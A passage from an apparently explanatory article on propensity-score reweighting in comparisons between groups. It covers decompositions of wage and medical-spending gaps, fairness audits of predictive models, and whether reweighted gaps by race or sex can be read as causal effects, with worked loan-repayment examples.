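Suppose instead that the gap is zero for applicants with a long history and 20 points for the rest, as in the earlier example about target populations. In group 1, applicants with a long history would then repay 90% of the time and the rest 50%, or 60% overall, and the total gap would be 25 points.

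| Comparison | Reweighted rate | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 with group 1's features | 75% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Group 1 with group 0's features | 80% | 20 points | 5 points |

Credit history explains 40% of the gap in one row and 80% in the other, because each row averages the unexplained gap over a different target population. A claim that features explain some percentage of a gap is therefore misleading unless it names that population.

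Słoczyński (2020), in *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions*, shows how much this can matter in real data. He used regressions instead of weights, but the averages are over the same populations. The data cover 11,826 Black and White children in American kindergartens, 81% of them White. In the autumn mathematics test, with features such as socioeconomic status, birth weight and the number of books at home held equal, White children scored higher by these amounts:

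| Population over which the gap is averaged | Gap in standardised score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| White children | 0.181 | 0.036 |
| Black children | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| All children | 0.157 | 0.031 |

The figure for White children is more than three times the figure for Black children. A reader who sees only the smaller figure would conclude that Black and White children with similar backgrounds start school at almost the same level.

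Many studies make the choice implicitly by running one regression on both groups with an indicator for race. Słoczyński shows that the estimate from such a regression is usually close to the average over the smaller group. Here it is 0.076, closer to the figure for Black children. In a sample with a Black majority, the estimate would be closer to the average over White people. The choice doesn't always make a large difference. Among men who worked full-time in 2017, the gap in log hourly wages was 0.131 averaged over White men and 0.136 averaged over Black men.

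Sometimes a lack of overlap determines which group can be reweighted to resemble the other. DiNardo mentions research on wealth in which nearly every Black person in the sample had a White counterpart with similar features, but many White people had no Black counterpart. An analyst can weight the White people to resemble the Black people, but not the reverse.

### Wage gaps with machine-learned propensities

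*Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) estimates propensities with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. One of its datasets covers 29,217 employed men and women in the United States in 2012. Men's average log wage was 0.261 higher than women's, which corresponds to wages about 30% higher. The features included marital status, education, region and experience.

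The doubly robust estimates of the unexplained part were 0.288 with women's pay as the reference and 0.269 with men's, each with a standard error of 0.010. Both are larger than the gap, so the explained part is negative. If men were paid on women's pay scale, they would earn slightly less than women do. Logistic and linear regressions gave almost the same results. Flachaire and Picard attribute this partly to the features, most of which are categorical and interact little.

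The features did not include occupation, so the unexplained part is a poor measure of unequal pay for the same job. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) examines how much such omissions could matter. Most of the gap it finds between the wages that men and women ask for remains unexplained after accounting for age, preferred occupation and preferred region. But unobserved factors, such as skills and experience, would account for the rest if they had about a third of the effect of occupation. The study calls that a substantial amount, since occupation is a powerful predictor, but skills, experience and more detailed preferences could plausibly reach it together. A large unexplained part is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment.

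Machine learning made more difference in a small dataset of 712 Hispanic workers in Chicago. The average log wage was 0.143 higher for native-born workers than for foreign-born workers. The features were age, gender and education, and the table shows the unexplained part of this gap.

| Method, with machine-learned propensities | Foreign-born pay as reference | Native-born pay as reference |
|---|---|---|
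| Weights left as they are | −0.079 | 0.450 |
| Weights rescaled to the right total | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| Doubly robust, rescaled weights | 0.119 | 0.134 |

The first row is useless because its weights may not add up to the right total. If log wages average 2.5, for example, a total that is 10% too low reduces a group's average by 0.25, more than the entire gap. Rescaling the weights removes this error. The doubly robust estimates are lower with logistic and linear regressions, at 0.087 and 0.072, and Flachaire and Picard suggest that these simpler models may be wrong. But the machine-learned estimates have standard errors of 0.07, so the differences could easily be chance.

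A flexible propensity model does not help when people have no counterparts in the other group. Flachaire and Picard cite a study that compared 1.7 million employees in Switzerland on the ten features that best explained men's wages. In the private sector, 55% of women had no comparable man, and the results depended on which of these women the researchers discarded.

To avoid discarding anyone, Flachaire and Picard change the reference. They compare each person with the average outcome of everyone who has the same features, regardless of group. The idea comes from a 1988 paper by the economist David Neumark. No propensity then appears in a denominator, so no weight can become extreme. The unexplained gender gap is 0.271 under this reference. In the Chicago data, the standard error falls from about 0.07 to 0.046.

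This stability has a drawback in the loan data, where the reference rates are 88.2% with a long credit history and 63.3% without one. These rates match the predictions of the unweighted model that uses only credit history. The explained part rises from 10 points to 12.4, and the unexplained part falls to 7.6. The extra 2.4 points are the proxy effect that propensity weighting is meant to remove.

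Flachaire and Picard warn that their reference counts hair length as explaining part of the wage gap if women have longer hair than men, even when hair has no effect on pay. In the extreme case, where the features identify everyone's group, each person's reference is the average pay for their own group, and the unexplained part of the gap is zero however unequal the pay. The analyst therefore has to choose the features carefully, even with a method that can handle hundreds of them.

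### Medical spending and the choice of features

Li and Li used the weights to compare medical spending by White and Asian adults in the United States. Their data, from a 2009 national survey, cover 9,830 non-Hispanic White adults and 1,446 Asian adults. On average, the White adults spent $2,764 more. Li and Li equalised health status, which they measured with age, gender, marital status, body mass index, general health scores and conditions such as diabetes, asthma and stroke.

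| Weights | Target population | White–Asian difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2,764 | 225 |
| Inverse probability | Everyone | $2,167 | 1,046 |
| Odds | People like the White adults | $2,310 | 1,054 |
| Overlap | Region where both groups are common | $1,227 | 220 |

The large standard errors come from the Asian adults whose features are much more typical of White adults. An Asian adult whose propensity for being White is 0.99 gets an inverse-probability weight of 100, while the group's average is about 8, so a few such people can determine the result.

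The inverse-probability and odds weights also failed to balance some features, leaving standardised differences between the weighted groups close to 1, ten times the usual limit of 0.1. Overlap weights reduced the difference to zero for every feature, as they always do when the propensities come from a logistic regression. Li and Li conclude that the two larger estimates are probably biased.

The inverse-probability estimate ($2,167) and the overlap estimate ($1,227) may also differ because they have different target populations. When one group is a small minority, the region of overlap resembles that minority, so the overlap estimate mostly describes people whose health is similar to that of Asian adults. The spending gap could actually be smaller for them. These data are too imprecise to separate this effect from bias, because the 95% interval for the inverse-probability estimate ($117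 to $4,217) includes the overlap estimate.

Li and Li equalise health because they follow the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which defines a disparity in health care as a difference in treatment that neither the patient's health nor their preferences justify. Under this definition, a difference that arises because one group is poorer or has worse insurance is part of the disparity. The weights should therefore equalise health and leave income, education, insurance and region as they are.

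Weighting a group on health alone also changes its mix of incomes, because health and income are related. Suppose that 20% of a group are in poor health, and that half of these people live in poverty, compared with 10% of the healthy. The group's poverty rate is 18%. Weighting the group so that 40% are in poor health raises its poverty rate to 26%.

A rank-and-replace adjustment reverses this side effect. Li and Li fitted a model of spending that includes health, socioeconomic features and race, and combined each person's socioeconomic features into a single index. They then ranked people on this index within their own race, counting each person by their weight. They gave someone at the 70th percentile of this weighted ranking the index value at the 70th percentile of the same race's unweighted distribution. They used the new index to predict everyone's spending and compared the weighted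 averages of the predictions. Johndrow and Lum's transformation also preserves ranks within each group, but it moves all groups to a common distribution instead of restoring each group's original one.

After the adjustment, the overlap estimate changed little, from $1,227 to $1,063. The inverse-probability estimate changed from $2,167 to −$933, so White adults now appeared to spend less than Asian adults. Its standard error was $1,963, which gives a 95% interval from about −$4,800 to $2,900. The change of sign therefore results from unstable weights and is not evidence that the true disparity is reversed.

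Deciding which features to equalise is still a substantive choice, however good the weights are. If Li and Li had added insurance to the features, they would have asked whether people with the same health and the same insurance receive the same care. That is a reasonable question, but its answer leaves out the effect of unequal insurance. The lender has a similar choice, because the gap in repayment is 20 points if credit history may differ and 10 points if it may not. Which gap to use depends on whether the lender regards the difference in histories as part of the problem. Even the Institute of Medicine's definition does not fully settle what to equalise, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure patients' preferences.

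### Comparing a model's performance across groups

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a difference between groups in accuracy or another performance measure doesn't necessarily mean a model is unfair, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict. People who audit models often treat any such difference as a sign of unfairness.

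Suppose that in both groups, 90% of applicants with a long credit history and 70% of the others repaid. The best possible model predicts 0.9 and 0.7. Its average squared error is 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 for applicants with a long history and 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 for the others. Because the two groups have different mixes of histories, the error is 0.12 in group 0 and 0.18 in group 1. No model that uses credit history could have a lower error for either group.

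To allow for such differences, Pfohl and colleagues choose a control variable V, which can be the features, the label or the model's own score. They then weight the entire population so that V has the same distribution as in group a. The weights are proportional to the propensity P(A=a|V), because P(v)·P(a|v) is proportional to P(v|a). If mᵢ is the model's performance on record i, the weighted performance is

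M_a = Σ P(a|vᵢ)·mᵢ / Σ P(a|vᵢ),

and the test statistic is

T_a = (average performance in group a) − M_a.

If T_a is zero for every group, the difference in performance is no larger than we would expect from the distribution of V. In this example, weighting everyone to match group 1's credit histories gives an error of 0.18, so T₁ is zero.

This method multiplies by the propensity instead of dividing by it. Pfohl and colleagues chose this form because the weights lie between 0 and 1, so no record can dominate the estimate the way those of a few Asian adults did in the spending data.

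The method can pass a bad model. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts a 0.9 probability of repayment for applicants with a long history, but predicts 0.3 for the others, 70% of whom repay. The table compares this model with the best model and also includes the original loan data, in which group 1 repays 10 percentage points less often at either level of history.

| Case | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Everyone, weighted to resemble group 1 | T₁ |
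|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same repayment rates, best model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Same repayment rates, bad model | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Original loan data, best model without A | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.022 |

The bad model widens the gap in error from 0.06 to 0.14, and most of the harm falls on group 1, where short histories are common. T₁ is still zero, because the model is equally wrong about members of group 0 with short histories. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that the weighted comparison cannot separate errors that a better model would avoid from errors that no model could avoid. An auditor therefore also needs to check how well the model fits, for example by comparing it with a more flexible one.

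In the last row of the table, the test detects that the relation between credit history and repayment differs between the groups, but it understates the difference because the weighted population includes group 1, so group 1 is partly compared with itself. Weighting group 0 alone to resemble group 1 gives an error of 0.183, which is 0.039 below group 1's, whereas the test gives a gap of 0.022. The understatement grows as the features become better at revealing the group. When they reveal it almost perfectly, the weighted population consists almost entirely of group a, and T_a is close to zero for any model. Bounded weights keep the estimates stable in this situation, but the test still hardly compares group a with the other group.

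The right control variable depends on how the groups differ. For a model that doesn't receive A, controlling for the features removes the difference in performance if the label depends on the features in the same way in every group. Controlling for the label removes it if people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group. If neither condition holds, neither variable is generally enough. For the best possible model that receives A, controlling for the score works because a given score corresponds to the same probability in every group.

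Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions with artificial data in seven settings. In each, they trained boosted decision trees on 50,000 records with one feature and two groups, and tested them on another 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. For models that didn't use A, controlling for the feature removed the difference between the groups in log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, in only two settings. In one, the label depended on the feature in the same way in both groups. In the other, the feature almost revealed the group, so there were few similar records to compare across groups.

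They also used census records from California, with six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. That share ranged from 20% among Hispanic adults to 50% among White adults. The other task was to predict which of about 729,000 people aged 65 or younger with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance.

For income, the features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly. For public insurance, the features generally did not explain the differences, so an auditor could not dismiss them as a result of each group's mix of features. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features but different race or ethnicity therefore differ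 more in public insurance than in income.

In the income model, a given score also corresponded to a different probability for the smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, than for everyone else. Adding race and ethnicity did not correct this. Only a separate model for each group did, possibly because the smallest group supplied just 8,910 of the records and the shared model fitted it poorly. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. They caution that both can be invalid if the people in the dataset do not represent those the model will assess, unless the auditor can say how those in the dataset were selected.

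## When a reweighted comparison can be read as a causal effect

After weighting, the two groups of loan applicants have the same mix of credit histories, but group 1 still repays 10 percentage points less often. Concluding that belonging to group 1 lowers a person's chance of repaying by 10 points requires causal assumptions that weighting alone does not justify.

### From balanced features to a causal effect

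Statisticians often define causal effects through potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have in group 1, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have in group 0. The data never contain both outcomes for any one person. The average effect of belonging to group 1 is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The weighted average outcome in group a is Σₓ P(x)·E[Y|x,a]. Three assumptions make it equal to E[Y(a)]:

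1. **Well-defined intervention.** Being in group a means one definite thing, and nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's group. The outcomes of people in group a are then their Y(a), so E[Y|x,a] = E[Y(a)|x,a].
2. **No unmeasured confounding.** Among people with the same features, group membership is independent of the potential outcomes, so E[Y(a)|x,a] = E[Y(a)|x].
3. **Overlap.** Every x that occurs has a positive probability in every group, so E[Y|x,a] exists for every term of the sum.

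Averaging E[Y(a)|x] over P(x) then gives E[Y(a)].

The proof that the weights balance the features assumes only overlap. The weighted gap therefore correctly describes the data even if the other two assumptions are false. Li and Li call it a "controlled" comparison because the usual word, "confounding", implies a causal question. Training a model on weighted data doesn't require those two assumptions either, since m(x) is an average of observed rates.

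According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, the "one definite thing" part of the first assumption is typically satisfied in fairness problems, because race and gender are intrinsic attributes. Much of the dispute described below is about whether that is true. The other part fails whenever people compete, for instance when a company has one vacancy and hiring one candidate means rejecting the rest.

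### Causes and consequences of the group

The meaning of the 10 points also depends on whether credit history comes before or after group membership. An arrow in the table means "affects", and both diagrams assume that no outside factor affects more than one of the three variables.

| Diagram | Raw gap (20 points) | Weighted gap (10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| X → A, X → Y, A → Y | Mixes the effect of A with that of X | Total effect of A |
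| A → X, X → Y, A → Y | Total effect of A | Direct effect of A, with X held fixed |

Both diagrams fit the loan data perfectly, so no statistical test on these three variables can distinguish them, and the analyst has to know which variable came first.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give an example of the first diagram. The sensitive attribute is a past conviction, since some US states prohibit discrimination on that basis. Gender affects both convictions and hiring. In their invented data, half of the applicants are men, and 99% of men but only 1% of women have a conviction. A conviction lowers the hiring rate from 20% to 6% for men and from 5% to 1% for women. Without weighting, however, the hiring rate is 6.0% for applicants with a conviction and 5.2% for those without one. After weighting on gender, the rates are 3.5% and 12.5%. The weighted comparison recovers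 the total effect here, although each woman with a conviction gets 99 times the weight of each man with one.

For race and sex, the second diagram is usually more accurate, because education, occupation, income and credit history all develop after birth. If past refusals of credit kept group 1's histories short, the harm from those short histories is part of the total effect of 20 points, and weighting on credit history removes it. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* calls this overcontrolling, and distinguishes features by when researchers measure them. A family's socioeconomic position at a child's birth may confound the comparison, because earlier social and historical processes link it to race. Socioeconomic position in adulthood is more plausibly a consequence of race.

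Weighting on a consequence can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose that half of each group comes from wealthy families, which the data don't record, and that both wealth and group affect credit history:

| | Long history, wealthy | Long history, not wealthy | Long history, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Group 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |

Suppose also that repayment depends only on wealth, so group membership and credit history have no effect on it. If 90% of wealthy applicants and 50% of the others repay, the repayment rate is 70% in both groups.

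However, members of group 1 rarely get a long history without wealth. Among applicants with a long history, 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 are wealthy, and among the rest the shares are 40% and 20%. Group 1's repayment rate is therefore 8 percentage points higher at either level of history. The total and direct effects are both zero, but weighting on history changes the gap from zero to 8 points. Under the second diagram, the weighted gap therefore can't be read as a direct effect if anything unmeasured affects both the feature and the outcome.

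### The dispute over race and sex as causes

Even the right diagram may not help if race and sex cannot be causes. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland wrote that there is "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a cause must be something an action could change, at least hypothetically, for the same person. No action could change someone's race and leave that person otherwise the same, so the effect of race is undefined and weighting cannot estimate it.

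Others reject the first premise. *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* points out that Judea Pearl and James Woodward, two leading theorists of causation, count any logically possible change in a variable as an intervention. They would see no intrinsic difficulty in defining an effect of race, provided the causal model is right. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* attributes much of the disagreement to philosophers asking what a causal statement means while epidemiologists ask whether their data justify a particular number. Someone can accept that race causes differences in health and still doubt that anyone can say how much lower a group's risk would have been had its members been of another race.

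The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a way to keep Holland's rule. They treat a decision-maker's perception of a person's race as the cause, instead of the race itself, because perception can be manipulated. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives the examples of changing the race stated on a job application and randomly assigning races to fictitious patients whom clinicians then diagnose.

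This proposal also changes which features precede the treatment. If the "treatment" occurs when a loan officer first perceives an applicant's race, the applicant's credit history already exists and can legitimately be balanced. The weighted gap in approvals can then be the total effect of the perception, if the data include everything else that the officer saw and that differs by race. The estimate has a narrower scope, because it leaves out any earlier discrimination that shaped the credit history. It also makes little sense for an outcome such as repayment, which the officer doesn't decide.

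*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* describes another response, which is to accept that some causes are beyond anyone's control and look for actions that would change their effects. For example, reinforcing buildings can reduce the harm from earthquakes, which nobody can prevent. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) apply similar reasoning to race. If an analyst adjusts for early-life socioeconomic status, the remaining gap can be interpreted as the inequality that would persist if the groups had the same distribution of that status. The intervention is on socioeconomic status, so this interpretation doesn't require imagining a change in a person's race. In *Rejoinder* (2014), they stress that adjusting for status later in life changes the interpretation.

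Under this reading, group 1's repayment rate in the loan data would rise from 65% to 75% if its members had group 0's credit histories. This reading still requires that credit history affects repayment as it appears to in the data. In the example with hidden wealth, giving group 1 longer histories would not change its repayment rate, although reweighting predicts an improvement.

VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the "effect of race" is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This reading requires treating all four as things that could hypothetically be changed, and controlling adequately for confounding. They acknowledge the difficulties.

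Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, take the more modest approach and say that they do not estimate the causal effect of race. Before a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) discusses a grant proposal, reviewers give it preliminary scores, and roughly half of proposals go no further. In data from 2014–2016, 56.4% of white applicants' proposals and 43.9% of Black applicants' proposals reached discussion. The researchers asked how this gap would change if both groups had the same distribution of one attribute, such as career stage, degree or the institution's level of funding. Only equalising the preliminary overall score could eliminate the gap. This result locates the gap in the scoring stage but doesn't explain why reviewers scored the proposals differently.

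The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the diagrams themselves. An arrow from race to credit history treats them as separate things, with one causing the other. They argue that race is a social category partly made up of unequal schooling, housing and access to credit. If they are right, changing race while holding these features fixed does not isolate the effect of race, because it removes part of what race consists of. They make a similar argument about sex.

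One reply to the objection is that narrower causal claims still hold. If employers call fewer applicants after a researcher changes only the name on a CV, the name made a difference, whatever race consists of. Another is that the objection applies more to some features than to others, since a single missed payment is hardly part of what race is. But these replies leave open which features a fair comparison should hold fixed, and the objection is hard to answer on that point.

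Li and Li avoid the dispute by making no causal claim. The balancing property of the propensity does not involve potential outcomes, so an analyst can report the spending gap between White and Asian adults with similar health without taking a position on what race is. This is the safest reading of a weighted gap, but it cannot show that anyone discriminated or that a policy would help. Courts often need a causal answer. Nabi and Shpitser cite a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

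### How discrimination studies use the weights

In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) use the weights to look for discrimination against individuals. For each person, they take the 15 most similar people in the data and compare how often the women and men among them had unfavourable outcomes. They weight each man by the odds that a person with his features is a woman.

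In their illustration, 4 of 7 women and 3 of 8 men have low incomes, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the five men with high incomes have a propensity of 0.8 for being women and the other three have a propensity of 0.5, each of the five gets a weight of 4 and each of the three gets a weight of 1. The men's weighted rate of low incomes falls to 3/23, or 13%, and the gap grows to 44 percentage points. The men who most resemble women have high incomes, so the traits they share with women cannot explain the women's low incomes.

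On the census income data, Qureshi and colleagues estimated the propensities from marital status, age, occupation and working hours. They found an average disadvantage of 20.2 points for women who were single, separated, divorced, widowed or living apart from their husbands, and 27.4 points for those of them in clerical jobs. Married women had an average advantage of 1.2 points. The unweighted comparison often overstated the discrimination against women. In a second dataset, which covered 1,994 American communities and had a high rate of violent crime as the outcome, the unweighted comparison understated the disadvantage of communities with a Black majority.

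It is hard to justify calling these results causal. The study treats marital status, occupation and hours as confounders, but all three are determined after a person's sex. If employers steer women into clerical work or offer them fewer hours, the weights remove the resulting loss of income from the comparison. The study also treats marital status as a legitimate explanation and equalises it, but then suggests that differences by marital status could be used in court as evidence of discrimination. It does acknowledge that a remaining gap can come from omitted features instead of discrimination.

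The result of reweighting depends on which confounders the propensity model includes. Qureshi and colleagues tested this by changing 80% of high incomes to low ones among divorced people, clerical workers or people with bachelor's degrees. Reweighting removed much of the effect of the first two changes, but not of the third, because the propensity model did not include education. An employer who underpaid clerical workers because most of them were women would therefore look better under this method.

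The survey's hiring example has the same problem in miniature. Twelve women and twelve men apply for jobs, and five of each are hired.

| Job type | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

Half of all applications are for flexible jobs. Weighting both groups to that mix gives a hiring rate of 50% for women and 37.5% for men, a gap of 12.5 points in favour of women. (The survey also prints a figure of 25 points for the version without rescaled weights, but that formula gives 12.5 as well, because each group's weights already add up to 24.)

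The survey presents 12.5 points as the average causal effect of gender. But it also says that women choose flexible jobs "for family reasons", which makes job type a consequence of gender. The 12.5 points are then at most a direct effect, and the total effect is zero if nothing confounds gender and hiring. The survey's invented counterfactual outcomes match the weighted estimate because they change each applicant's gender but not the job.

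The survey compares this example to graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of men and 34% of women. The gap largely disappears or reverses after adjusting for department. That is good evidence about how departments treated their applicants, but it doesn't explain why women applied to the more selective departments or whether the university should have given those departments more places. The survey lists department both as a feature to balance and as a consequence of gender, and reweighting cannot determine which role is right.

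### Separating the paths

Some effects of gender may be fair grounds for a decision while others are not. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a construction company that considers applicants' physical strength and number of children. Gender affects both, but only strength is relevant to the job. They define discrimination as the effect of the sensitive attribute along unacceptable paths, which here are the direct path from gender to the hiring decision and the path through number of children. A strength test would be unacceptable for accountants, so the choice of paths depends on the job. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which builds on their work, also leaves this choice to the ethical standards of each field.

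To estimate a direct effect by weighting, the analyst splits the features into c, which precede the group, and m, which follow from it. Each member of group 1 gets the weight

[1 / P(A=1|c)] · [P(m|A=0,c) / P(m|A=1,c)],

and each member of group 0 gets 1/P(A=0|c). The first factor balances the earlier features. The second gives group 1 the later features that people with the same c have in group 0. By Bayes' rule, the whole weight equals

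P(A=0|m,c) / [P(A=1|m,c) · P(A=0|c)],

so two propensity models are enough, one with the later features and one without them.

If credit history is a consequence of the group and there are no earlier features, the weight in the loan data is 7.5 for group 1 applicants with long credit histories and 0.83 for the rest of group 1. The 100 applicants with long histories then count as 750, and the other 300 count as 250. With these weights, group 1 repays 75% of the time, against 85% in group 0. The direct effect is therefore −10 points, and the other 10 points of the total effect occur through credit history.

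Unlike a regression, this weighted estimator does not need a model of the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser simulated 4,000 records with a direct effect of about 3. Weighting with the correct propensities gave an estimate of 3.01, while a wrong outcome model gave 2.7. They then used the wrong model to constrain the effect to below 0.5. The constraint appeared to work, but a more robust estimator still found an effect of 3.07.

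If a later feature and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, the direct effect cannot be calculated from the data. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that cause or calculating limits for the effect. A third option is to estimate the effect along a larger set of paths, which gives an upper limit if the effects along all of them have the same sign. They reject an earlier proposal to delete inconvenient arrows from the diagram, calling the deletion "redefining success".

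New cases still come from the unrepaired distribution, so Nabi and Shpitser predict only from features whose distribution the repair does not change, and average over the rest. With the weighting estimator, they can use only features that precede group membership. The loan example has no such features, so every applicant would get the same prediction.

### Why weighting does not give counterfactual fairness

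Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, including any effects of that change on their other features. This condition applies to each individual's prediction, whereas demographic parity concerns the distribution of predictions in each group.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a model that predicts fraud from income. They assume that income on a scale from 0 to 1 follows

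income = 0.5 + 0.2·N + U,

where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. Setting N to 0 and keeping U gives the income he would have had as an immigrant, 0.7. The model treats Bob fairly if it gives the same prediction for both incomes.

Reweighting changes how much Bob's record counts in training, but his record still contains an income of 0.9. Reweighting does not calculate the income of 0.7, and the weighted loss does not penalise a model for making different predictions for the two incomes.

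A weighted model of the loan data can be far from counterfactually fair. If the group affects credit history and nothing confounds the two, moving everyone from group 0 to group 1 would reduce the share of long histories from 75% to 25%. At least half of the applicants would have a different history, and their predictions would change by 20 points with weights and 25 without. But if the group does not affect credit history, every model that uses only credit history is counterfactually fair, with or without weights.

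Kusner and colleagues predict only from estimates of background variables, such as Bob's U, and features that the sensitive attribute does not affect. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment replaces a feature with a value based on rank, so it comes close to this method if people would keep their rank when they changed groups.

The estimates depend heavily on the causal diagram. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2·10¹⁸ diagrams, many of which cannot be distinguished using data alone. In a simulation, they used an algorithm to infer diagrams from repeated resamples of the data and measured how much a logistic regression's counterfactual predictions varied between them. The average variance was 0.0126 with no prior knowledge and 0.0006 when they specified that the sensitive attribute came before the other features.

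*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses weights to pursue causal fairness, but they are not propensity weights. One neural network follows an assumed causal diagram and learns to predict each variable from its causes. A second network shares its parameters but sets everyone's sex to female or male and recalculates the variables that sex affects. Records whose predicted outcome changes little between the two settings get more weight.

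On census data, this reduced the estimated total effect of sex on income from 0.185 to 0.002, while the propensity method of Qureshi and colleagues reduced it to 0.021. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for all four classifiers tested. To assess counterfactual fairness, the researchers compared average outcomes within subgroups defined by race and country of birth. In the two subgroups they report, the effect fell from about 0.125 to 0.003 or less. Even an average effect of zero in a subgroup would be a much weaker result than an unchanged prediction for each member.

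Kusner and colleagues' approach also had drawbacks in the same tests. A logistic regression that used only features unaffected by sex was 76.4% accurate, compared with 81.7% on the original data. Adding estimated background variables raised accuracy to 81.6% but left an effect of 0.112 in one subgroup, possibly because the assumptions about those variables were wrong.

The neural method also reduces the measured effect by changing how much weight each person gets, which doesn't change what anyone's income would have been. The highest weights tended to go to older people from Europe and Asia, and the lowest to younger Black people from Caribbean countries such as Jamaica and Haiti. A dataset that looks fairer with respect to sex can therefore give less influence to people a lender may also have reason to protect.
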